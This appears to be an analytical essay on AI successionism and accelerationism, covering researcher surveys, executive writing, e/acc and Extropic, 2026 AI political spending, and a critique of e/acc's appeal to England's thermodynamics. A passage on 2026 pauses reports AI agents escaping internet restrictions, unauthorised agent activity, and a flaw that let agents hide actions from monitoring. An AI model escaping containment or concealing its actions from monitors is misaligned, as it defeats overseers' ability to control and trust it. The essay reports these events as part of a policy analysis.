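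Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* goes further and calls this kind of pro-extinction ideology "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley". It names Larry Page as an example, but we know his views only second-hand. Critch, Lanier and Sun all talked to insiders and describe a minority, so their rough agreement deserves more weight than Truthdig's claim. The amount of press coverage is also a bad guide to how common the belief is, because writers keep returning to the same people. Price draws on Page and Richard Sutton, and most discussions of the subject feature Sutton and Daniel Faggella.

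### What surveys have asked

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly measured how likely they think a catastrophe is. In 2022, Katja Grace's team asked published machine learning researchers to divide 100 percent of probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapidly growing human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The median respondent put 5 percent on the worst outcome (Grace 2023, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect*).

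A successionist would have trouble answering that question. If he is sure that AI will replace humanity and thinks this would be wonderful, he could put his 100 percent on "extremely good", because that is his opinion, or on "extremely bad", because the question gives human extinction as its example. Readers of the results couldn't identify him either way, since the first answer would make him look like an ordinary optimist and the second like someone terrified of AI.

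Grace's group repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. The organisers worried that phrasing might affect the results, so they wrote three versions of the extinction question, one of which covered only the next hundred years, and assigned them at random. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, reports in its *FAQ* that the median answer to each version was either 5 or 10 percent.

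BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* also reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But 68.3 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48 percent of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. So about a third of all respondents were optimistic on balance but still saw at least a 5 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. They could keep working on AI simply because they expect it to turn out well.

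The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. This question comes closer to accelerationism, but it can't distinguish the two views in this debate. For example, a researcher may want AI sooner because a parent has Alzheimer's disease.

Some researchers object to the survey itself. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that almost any result on some of the questions could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. The medians were similar across versions of the question, which shows that small changes in phrasing mattered little. That doesn't resolve van Erven's objection, since people can give consistent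 answers even if every version is vague.

Public polling has similar limits. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reports that Americans who estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 gave a median answer of around 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent. This can happen when many people think the risk is tiny and the rest give a wide range of much higher estimates, so "the public expects a 15 percent chance" would describe hardly anyone's view. The organisation also found that the public worries much less about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

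These extinction questions measured what published researchers and ordinary Americans expected to happen. No one, including founders, was asked whether replacement would be acceptable, good or required. So the answers can't show how common successionism is among the people who run AI companies, and the high extinction estimates are not evidence of it. If anything, researchers who classified extinction as "extremely bad" were saying they opposed it.

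A survey on succession would need careful wording, because "extinction" covers very different events. A contributor to *Unpicking Extinction*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, points out that the word makes people imagine violence. A new kind of being that killed us would be a murderer, not a worthy successor. But if everyone gradually changed into something else, the species would technically be extinct without anything bad having to happen. A pollster could ask whether it would be acceptable for AI systems to kill everyone alive, and then whether it would be acceptable for people to choose, over several centuries, to have fewer children until only AI remained. Many people who answered no to the first question might answer yes to the second, and a single question about "replacement" would group them with people who accept the killing. The pollster would also need separate questions about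 whether the outcome would be good and whether anybody must help bring it about.

### What AI executives publish

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) searched the writing of powerful people for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive and often uncritical trust in technology to solve social problems. He used critical discourse analysis, which means reading texts closely for what their wording takes for granted and relating that to the power of those who wrote them.

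He began with 19 people who decide how AI gets funded and built. They were chief executives and technology chiefs at the leading generative AI companies and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, along with partners at venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, plus Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. He collected 32 of their essays, opinion pieces and book chapters, each at least 750 words long and published since 2017. He kept 14, two each from the seven people who had written the most: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

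Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences. "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", his own example, gets one label for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for promising a utopian future. Other labels record how an author responds to worries about AI, for instance by dismissing them or by proposing a remedy that isn't technological. He counted labels per 1,000 words, gave the central ones double weight, and added them into a pro-doctrine total and an anti-doctrine total. From these he worked out two scores:

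- Adherence = pro − anti
- Balance = the smaller of the two totals ÷ (pro + anti)

A 2,000-word text might have six sentences that call technology the driver of progress (weight 2 each) and four that overrate efficiency (weight 1 each). Its score per 1,000 words is then 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. If the author's replies to critics add 2 and the anti-doctrine total is 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is entirely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

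The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Andreessen's two essays were extreme and one-sided. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way, while a later essay of his mixed utopian hopes with serious criticism, which Pérez-Urbina calls "benign techno-optimism". In 10 of the 14 texts, the author both promised something close to utopia and described technology as the main or inevitable engine of progress. Authors often admitted that AI has risks, but frequently did so to introduce a proposal for more technology. After the launch of ChatGPT, enthusiasm generally grew and the authors' views moved further apart.

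The scoring is biased toward finding support for the doctrine. Refuting a worry about AI raises the pro-doctrine total whether or not the refutation is sound, so an author who corrects a false claim about AI looks more like a believer. Mentioning someone else's criticism also raises the total, while acknowledging a risk in one's own voice lowers it. Pérez-Urbina says, however, that the scores are rough guides to where closer reading is needed and do not measure anyone's beliefs.

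The choice of texts matters more for successionism. He left out tweets and most interviews, where people have made many of their best-known remarks about replacement. Musk had published nothing long enough to qualify. Altman's essay on merging with machines isn't among the 14 texts, though two of his later pieces are. None of the labels cover whether an author thinks machines should succeed us. The study does show that "Silicon Valley thinking" varies, and that talk of inevitable progress is common in executives' most carefully written work. Readers who have come to see progress as inevitable are close to accepting the prediction claim, but that belief doesn't take them beyond it.

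### TESCREAL and the charge of religion

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the belief's roots in a group of movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to improve itself explosively. Rationalists are an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning, and longtermists believe the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share ideas, members and funders, that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that together they supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence.

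The blog post *They might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023) quotes a critic who distinguishes three kinds of extinction. *Terminal* extinction means that our species disappears. *Final* extinction means that it disappears and leaves no successors. *Normative* extinction means that we have successors, but they lack something they ought to have. According to this critic, TESCREAL thinkers care only about avoiding final and normative extinction, and would count some futures without *Homo sapiens* as good. This description fits Faggella almost exactly. He fears an unworthy successor, which would be a normative extinction, and so he can campaign against that while welcoming terminal extinction. A promise to "prevent human extinction" is therefore unclear until the speaker says which kind they mean.

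But it is too broad as a description of all seven movements. Critch published his warning about successionism for effective altruists, and says he shares certain values with many of them. He calls sacrificing humanity for a transhumanist future "unnecessarily disloyal". Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, calls the ideology false and dangerous in an attack on successionism that appeared on a rationalist forum. So two of successionism's sharpest opponents were writing for audiences inside the bundle. A shared history may explain why these people use the same vocabulary, but it can't show that any one of them wants humanity replaced. Even if Gebru and Torres have traced the eugenic ancestry correctly, a critic still has to read what a present-day member wrote to determine what that person believes and whether the belief is right.

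Other critics think the belief resembles a religion. De Garis wrote of godlike machines, Altman hopes to have his mind uploaded after death, and the e/acc founders speak of following the will of the universe. In 2014, Lanier called the expectation that machines will take over a mythology. Pérez-Urbina names one part of his doctrine the "Cult of Technology" and looks for language that gives technology nearly magical powers. On this reading, people who no longer believe in God have kept the old story of a fallen body, an approaching end and a higher life to come, but have put a machine at its centre.

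The resemblance to religion may well explain the idea's emotional force. Verdon's physics relieved his gloom about the fate of the universe, and people have often turned to religion for the same relief. But a belief's resemblance to religion has no bearing on whether it is true. Christians long believed that the world had a beginning, and cosmologists later found evidence for one. The comparison also fits the successionists' opponents, who warn of a coming catastrophe and ask people to change their ways in time.

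One person Vox interviewed sees potentially nothing wrong with thinking of AI as a new type of person, or even a new type of God, but objects that it is then no longer obvious whom technologists are working for. A mathematician's proof stays true even if nobody reads it, the interviewee argues, but technologists "only make sense if there's a designated beneficiary". A successionist can answer that the machine is the beneficiary, as a child is of its parents' efforts. People can then at least examine whether the machine is the sort of thing that can benefit.

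### Kulveit's hypothesis that the belief relieves distress

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) gives the most developed account of why the idea might spread. Kulveit uses "meme" to mean an idea that people copy from one another, and memes that suit the people who hold them get copied more. He examines what successionism does for the people who adopt it and sets aside whether it is true.

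His answer starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic argument that it might end badly, but they build it anyway, and like everybody else they want to see themselves as heroes. They may also feel sad that machines will make human achievements pointless, dread a catastrophe, or worry about ending up on the wrong side of history. Yet they grew up with good reasons to think that technological progress improves life. An idea that removed all these tensions would be very attractive. It would have to let builders believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

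Successionism can present AI as humanity's child, which makes the builder a parent, and replacement as inevitable, which frees him from blame. Kulveit thinks people assemble the ideology from existing material, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism and Moravec's "mind children". He adds that AI systems may now carry some of the same ideas, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win people's affection and help. Companies counter this by training their models to seem harmless, and Kulveit says the overall effect is unclear.

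He also admits that successionism is not the usual way to relieve this distress. Builders more often tell themselves that it is better for the good guys to get there first, or that the risk isn't so high. So the hypothesis still has to explain why a few people choose this stranger consolation over the comfortable ones. Critch's list suggests a possible explanation, which is that some people come to successionism for reasons that have little to do with distress, such as misanthropy.

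It isn't certain that the distress exists. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI lab a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while to outsiders it sounds like an aircraft maker's safety chief announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes will end in catastrophe. Somebody who uses the number as shorthand may not be distressed by it. The early believers don't fit Kulveit's account well either. Verdon was gloomy about the fate of the universe, and he saw AI as part of the solution. De Garis remained frightened of the machines he wanted to build, so the belief relieved very little of his distress.

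Kulveit's choice of quotations is open to criticism. He includes a passage from Andreessen's manifesto among the raw materials of successionism because it borrows from the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who also helped to write the Fascist Manifesto. But in that passage Andreessen says that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is close to the opposite of what successionists believe. Kulveit's use of the passage combines selective quotation with guilt by association, and a reader who knew Andreessen only from Kulveit's essay would mistake him for a successionist.

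In the first long comment under the essay, a reader objects more broadly that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and says that one could write much the same essay about AI safety. That seems right, since people who believe they are saving the world from AI can also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he has notes on the "doom memeplex" as well, and that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology. If so, readers who find successionism less convincing after his essay have learned nothing about whether it is false, because the same treatment would have weakened a true belief. Kulveit doesn't claim otherwise. He puts his counter-arguments in an appendix and leaves the full case against the ideology for elsewhere.

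The hypothesis has a testable consequence. Kulveit writes that the tension grows stronger the closer a person is to AGI, in time and in social network. If so, successionist views should be more common among engineers who train the most powerful models than among, say, database programmers at the same companies, and more common now than in 2015. What Critch and Lanier heard at work and at dinners is consistent with this, but neither compared AI researchers with anybody else.

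Even a clear difference between the two groups would not be enough, because people who already like the idea of a machine successor may go into AI for that reason. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to survey engineers when they are hired and again a few years later, asking each time how likely they think catastrophe is, how much it troubles them, and whether they would find replacement acceptable. If Kulveit is right, those who move towards successionism should mostly be the ones who were troubled at the start and kept building, and they should feel better afterwards. Engineers who never thought the risk was high should move much less. If the engineers who hold the view were calm all along, or held it before they were hired, something other than distress is spreading it.

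## What believers and their allies have done with money and influence

No one has surveyed founders and investors about whether they feel a duty to build superintelligence, so the next place to look is their spending. But spending alone seldom reveals a motive. A person might fund faster AI development because he thinks humanity ought to build superintelligence, because he wants America to beat China, because he expects to get rich, or for all three reasons.

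### Extropic

Guillaume Verdon founded e/acc, a movement for acceleration, and runs a company that could advance its aims. In 2022, the year he helped write e/acc's founding notes, he started Extropic to make a new kind of computer chip. Ordinary chips use a lot of energy to suppress random electrical noise so that each calculation comes out exactly right. But generative AI relies on randomness, as when a chatbot calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one. Extropic's chips use the noise in their transistors to make such draws directly, which the company says could cut energy use by orders of magnitude.

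Extropic (2023) called its first $14.1 million of funding a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine" and said its supercomputer was assembling itself from the future. Kindred Ventures, an early backer of Uber, led the round. Garry Tan, who had put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, also invested, as did Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which Verdon, Extropic's founder, writing as Beff Jezos, told rivals that his side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". If he meant it, his aims for the company went far beyond serving its customers.

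He gave a more ordinary account soon after the announcement, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He said that he and his colleagues were dissatisfied with quantum computing, where noise was their biggest problem, and had noticed that a growing share of the world's computing was going to generative AI. He also said that it is inspiring to contribute to "the growth of this beautiful machine". He called that feeling "a sort of neuro hack" that gives him energy to work late, so he may both believe in the higher purpose and find it useful.

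By July 2026 the company was using patriotic language. Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, in which Verdon promised to help "return the United States to compute dominance". NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists six other recipients, including the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which could get four times as much, and says the government will take a minority stake in each. The department wanted a stronger American supply chain and would fund companies to build it whether or not they shared Verdon's beliefs. Five weeks after the announcement, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), a research post, described the goal as "the ultimate physical substrate for intelligence" and pointed to the market's "seemingly insatiable" demand for computing.

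Founders adjust their pitches to their audience, so the change of language doesn't prove that Verdon changed his mind. But the patriotic reason fits badly with the cosmic one. If the universe favours whatever captures more energy, a laboratory in Shanghai would do as well as one in Massachusetts. Verdon needs another reason to want America in particular to win, such as loyalty, a preference for free markets, or a financial interest in the $75 million.

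Other companies have raised more money for similar chips without Verdon's philosophy. Normal Computing (2026), which also develops physics-based hardware, had raised over $85 million by March 2026, and its pitch was that data centres will run short of energy around 2030. Unconventional AI, another start-up looking for alternatives to standard AI chips, raised $475 million in its first round, according to Fortune (2026). So investors had commercial reasons to back Extropic. Extropic's *Thermodynamic PIONEERS* now lists RTX Ventures, the investment arm of a defence contractor, among its backers. The business and the philosophy may even have a common origin, since Verdon told Fridman that the e/acc notes were an experiment in applying the physics he already knew to the world around him.

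### Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz co-led the funding of Unconventional AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* describes the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as among the largest investors in AI companies. Andreessen thinks delaying AI causes deaths, and his firm makes money when AI companies grow. Either reason would lead him to make the same investments.

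His political spending raises the same difficulty. In August 2025 the firm launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), one affiliate supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, though the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

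Joe Lonsdale, another investor who gave to the committee, calls e/acc "an important movement that resonates with us" in his introduction to an interview with Verdon in *Ep 76*. But the hope he expresses is for people in the West, where he wants e/acc to inspire a cultural and then a technological renaissance.

When Leading the Future (2025) released its first advertisements, it said it wanted jobs, economic growth, national security, American leadership in AI and a single national set of rules. One advertisement supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. Gold (2025) notes in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that it didn't mention AI directly and focused on promoting American technology investment in the race to beat China. The donors may have had loftier motives than their advertisements suggest, since consultants choose words that will win votes. But Andreessen's claim that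 AI will save lives would also have suited a campaign advertisement well, and the committee opened with China instead.

### The campaign against state AI laws

Leading the Future's main demand is that federal rules replace state ones. Weigel (November 2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that President Trump was also pushing to stop state regulations that could slow the industry. His technology adviser, David Sacks, had just warned that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. Meta set up a separate committee, partly to oppose state rules.

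The super PAC Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress who had written the RAISE Act, which sets safety standards for AI. Its strategist, Zac Moffatt, told Fox News that the group backed candidates who saw the need for a national framework (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). An AI company might want a national framework because complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive, and a nationalist might want one because compliance takes time, while a believer in the duty to build superintelligence would object to anything that delayed the work.

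Verdon objects to regulation for different reasons. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power". He also worried that requiring people to register their chips and models with the government would make many hobbyists give up, including some who might later have made discoveries about AI safety. His argument only partly supports the campaign against state laws. A light federal law might leave developers freer overall, but it would also move authority from fifty states to Washington, and he says he fears concentrated authority.

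The federal government says it backs AI development to compete with other countries, and this is probably a real reason. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure the minerals and other supplies AI needs. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who created it, said the goal was to make America "the arsenal of AI in this century". People with that goal can be excellent allies for accelerationists without sharing any of their views about evolution or the universe.

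### The November 2026 midterms

Public First, a rival network, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. Its founders include Brad Carson, the former congressman who spoke up for human flourishing at Faggella's symposium. Scripps News reported that the network had raised $80 million by then, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives both networks' results, though two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when it was published.

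| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One light federal framework | Stricter oversight |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it supported many candidates in safe seats, often people without much of a record on AI. Bores lost his primary in June, but several of the committee's riskier candidates lost in November, including Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. The committee and its close allies spent an estimated $4.1 million to $4.8 million on her. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each written a major state AI law, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

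Both networks had largely withdrawn before election day. HR NEWS, relaying an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. AI had become unpopular. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their decision. According to the same article, Brockman backed out of a further $25 million gift in September. The article gives no reason, but he may have doubted the cause or the committee's chances. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

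The committee mostly backed likely winners and spent heavily to punish one prominent critic, as one would expect of an industry lobby. But sincere believers might do the same, since they also want to win. Andreessen and Horowitz's wider donations are even harder to interpret, because some of the money may have had little to do with AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts their contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

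### Why the same spending fits different motives

A simple rule of probability explains why these cases reveal so little. To update the odds that an investor believes in a duty to build, compare how likely believers and profit-seekers are to do what he did:

New odds = old odds × (chance a believer would do it ÷ chance a profit-seeker would do it)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 AI investor in 20 believes in the duty and the other 19 only want returns. The odds that an investor is a believer are then 1 to 19. If nearly everyone in both groups would invest in a promising chip company, making that investment barely changes the odds. But suppose that 20 percent of believers would give away a valuable chip design to speed up the field, and only 1 percent of profit-seekers would. Believers are then 20 times as likely to do it, so the odds that an investor who gives a design away is a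 believer rise to 20 to 19, slightly better than even.

By the same rule, lobbying against state laws reveals little, since both groups would support it, and Andreessen's profits don't count against his sincerity.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

Some of the companies building the most capable systems also slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them got past its internet restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

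Someone who thought humanity must build superintelligence as fast as possible, whatever happened to people, would not have wanted these pauses, but a company that cared only about profit might well have paused too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a serious accident could cost it far more than 11 days of training. The pause also left questions open. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

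Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September essay that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that developers should also slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing or endorsing takes little effort, though employees who sign may displease their bosses. Anthropic's immediate commitment was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which is useful but doesn't by itself slow AI development.

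Amodei's motives deserve the same scrutiny as Andreessen's. A leading AI company could benefit if everyone slowed down, because its rivals would find it harder to catch up. It could also benefit from safety rules that it already follows and others don't. Anthropic's donations to Public First are therefore consistent with both a sincere fear of catastrophe and ordinary self-interest.

Musk's conduct is even harder to interpret. Senator Ted Cruz says Musk once told him that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of destroying humanity. Musk also endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Yet he spent more than $445 million on the midterms, including about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, while a Republican president was telling the United Nations that there was no reason to rein in AI. Many other issues could explain his spending, but it suggests that slowing AI was not his deciding concern.

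### Conduct that would tell the motives apart

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is more informative than any of these endorsements. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, he warned that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was marketing. He reportedly left before his equity had vested, giving up shares in one of the most valuable AI companies. That is strong evidence that he was sincere, though it can't show what his former colleagues believe. A chief executive would provide similar evidence by halting a profitable model while competitors kept selling theirs.

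Commitment to acceleration could also require sacrifices. Verdon could publish his chip designs for anyone to manufacture, including Chinese companies. That would speed up AI, but he would lose his lead and probably his government funding. Andreessen could pay for medical AI that would save patients too poor to ever earn his firm a return. Extropic's fundraising and the donations to Leading the Future weren't sacrifices of this kind, since anyone hoping to profit from AI could have made the same choices.

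Even a costly donation to speed up AI wouldn't show whether the donor wanted AI to serve people or replace them. One test would be to ask the donor to fund a control system that made a superintelligence slower and more expensive but kept humans in charge. A techno-optimist who wants AI to benefit people has good reason to pay for it, while a successionist would be paying to restrain the machine he wants to put in charge.

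## The argument from physics

Verdon and his co-founders gave physics as their reason for accelerating AI, and anyone can check that reasoning without knowing their motives. They set it out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as a list of loosely connected points. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself into structures that capture more energy and dissipate it.
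2. Life is such a structure. Evolution and intelligence continue the same process, because they make living things better at finding energy.
3. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms of the same kind, and smarter civilisations capture more energy.
4. The universe therefore favours futures with greater and smarter civilisations.
5. So we should follow this tendency and speed it up, which includes building intelligence that doesn't depend on biology.

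Steps 1 to 4 are claims about the world, while step 5 is a claim about what people should do. For step 1, the founders rely on work that Jeremy England did as a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They take it to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy, but England's papers support a much narrower claim.

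### Entropy, free energy and dissipation

The molecules in a cup of coffee could be arranged in a vast number of ways without the coffee looking or feeling any different. Entropy measures the number of such arrangements on a logarithmic scale. When hot coffee cools in a cold room, the total entropy of the cup and the room rises, because there are far more ways to spread the energy through the room than to keep it in the cup. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy almost never falls.

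Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as turning a wheel or building a protein. Sunlight, sugar and charged batteries all supply it. Dissipation is the conversion of free energy into heat that spreads through the surroundings. After a battery has run a fan, all the energy still exists, but it is now in slightly warmer air and can't run another fan. Living things stay organised by dissipating free energy. They take in food or light and give off heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings by more than they lower their own.

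Dissipation also makes events hard to reverse. Billiard balls slow down because friction turns their motion into heat in the cloth. To roll them back to where they started, the atoms of the cloth would have to return that heat as a perfectly coordinated push. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published a general rule for how unlikely such a reversal is. If a process adds S units of entropy to its surroundings, it is e^S times as likely to run forwards as backwards, where e is about 2.718. A process that adds 10 units is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards.

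### The least heat a bacterium must release

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, used this rule to work out how much heat anything that copies itself must give off. One bacterium readily becomes two, but two almost never turn back into one bacterium and a supply of uneaten food. The more lopsided those chances are, the more entropy the copying must produce. For a simple self-replicator, England derived this inequality:

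β Δq + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

- g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies of itself.
- δ (delta) is the rate at which a new copy falls apart into exactly the ingredients it came from.
- Δq is the average heat released in making one copy.
- β (beta) is 1 divided by the temperature of the surroundings, in units that turn heat into entropy.
- Δs is the change in the internal entropy of the whole system, including food and waste, when one copy forms.
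- ln is the natural logarithm.

The left side is the total entropy that one round of copying produces. If a replicator makes copies 1,000 times as fast as they revert to ingredients, the right side is ln(1,000), so each round of copying must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy.

England then applied the same reasoning to *E. coli*, a bacterium that can divide every 20 minutes in rich broth. He needed to know the probability that a cell would turn back into its food. Nobody has seen this happen, so he instead used the probability of an event that must be more likely, in which all the peptide bonds holding the cell's proteins together break by themselves. He estimated that a cell has 1.6 billion of these bonds and that each lasts about 600 years in water.

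The cell would be most likely to fall apart in this way over about one minute, since over a longer period more old bonds would break but the cell would also build new ones. The chance that a particular bond breaks in a given minute is roughly one in 300 million, which has a natural logarithm of about −20. Allowing for the new bonds brings the figure to about 21 units of entropy per bond. England doubled this to 42 because the surviving cell would probably divide too, so two cells would have to disintegrate to leave only one. Arranging loose food into an orderly cell adds at most about 10 units per bond to the heat required.

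Experimenters had found that *E. coli* gives off 220 units of heat per bond, less than six times the minimum of 42. England thought this remarkably efficient for an organism that must also cope with many other environments.

England's result sets a minimum for dissipation, but it doesn't predict that living things will dissipate as much as possible. Climbing a mountain also takes a minimum number of calories, and it doesn't follow that hikers try to burn as many as they can. A replicator that releases more heat has a higher *maximum* growth rate, but the inequality doesn't imply that it will reach that maximum. England wrote that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while releasing the same amount of heat, and that slow steps in its chemistry probably hold it back.

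Being less durable can also let a replicator copy itself faster. England considered an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and lasts about four years. He estimated that it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. To copy itself as fast, DNA, which lasts some 30 million years, would have to release 16 kilocalories, more than the reaction can supply. This fits poorly with the founders' view that the universe favours ever greater and more capable structures.

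Even the minimum may be less informative about living things than it seems. Real bacteria die and leave waste rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that copying and dying are separate processes, so no general law connects their rates to the heat released. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* cells die per generation. With that death rate in place of δ, the inequality requires only 7.6 units of entropy for a whole bacterium, which produces about 330 billion. Splitting a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, dissipates about 20 units.

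Kolchinsky also shows that a replicator can't have both a fixed rate of copying and a fixed rate of reverting to its ingredients. If single copies mostly fell apart into their ingredients unaided, new ones would also mostly form unaided, and the existing copies would hardly be replicating. He accepts the general rule that links irreversibility to entropy and objects only to reading England's inequality as a law about growth and death. If he is right, the bacterium example supports e/acc even less than England's version does.

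### From a minimum to dissipative adaptation

The inequality compares a process with its reverse, whereas step 1 of the founders' argument compares different futures. Knowing that water flows downhill doesn't tell us which of two valleys it will end up in. England took up the harder question of comparing different futures in his work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea the founders cite by name.

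England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, proposed a general mechanism that "may be applicable" to a broad class of driven systems, meaning those that receive work from an outside source, such as light or shaking. In a tray of sticky particles that somebody keeps shaking, for example, a cluster now and then absorbs enough energy to break apart and form a new arrangement, and then loses that energy as heat. It can't easily go back, because the heat has gone. Over time the particles may collect in arrangements that absorbed and dissipated a lot of work as they formed, and these can look well suited to that particular kind of shaking.

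Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, set out the mathematics. Suppose a system could end up in state A or state B. In simplified form, their result is:

ln(chance of A ÷ chance of B) = size + access + dissipation − fluctuation

Each term on the right is a difference between A and B:

- Size is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as that state, on a logarithmic scale.
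- Access reflects how easily the system could get back to its starting point. A low barrier makes travel easier in both directions, so states that are easy to leave this way are also easy to reach.
- Dissipation is the average heat the system gives off on its way to the state.
- Fluctuation reflects how much that heat varies from one route to another.

If A involves 10 more units of dissipation than B and the other terms are equal, A is about 22,000 times as likely. The founders' word "exponentially" comes from this relationship. But if A also lies behind higher barriers that lower its access term by 12 units, the total is −2, and B is about seven times as likely as A even though it dissipates less. Perunov and colleagues say that the equation is easiest to understand by varying one term while holding the others fixed. The founders kept the dissipation term but left out the condition that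 the other terms are fixed.

They also changed what the term describes. It measures the heat released while a structure was forming. A structure that released a lot of heat then doesn't have to keep doing so, let alone look for more energy.

The physicists were more cautious about living things. Perunov and colleagues call one step in their derivation "heuristic", and in the abstract of the version published in 2016 they claim only "a possible analogy" with the way evolutionary adaptations emerge.

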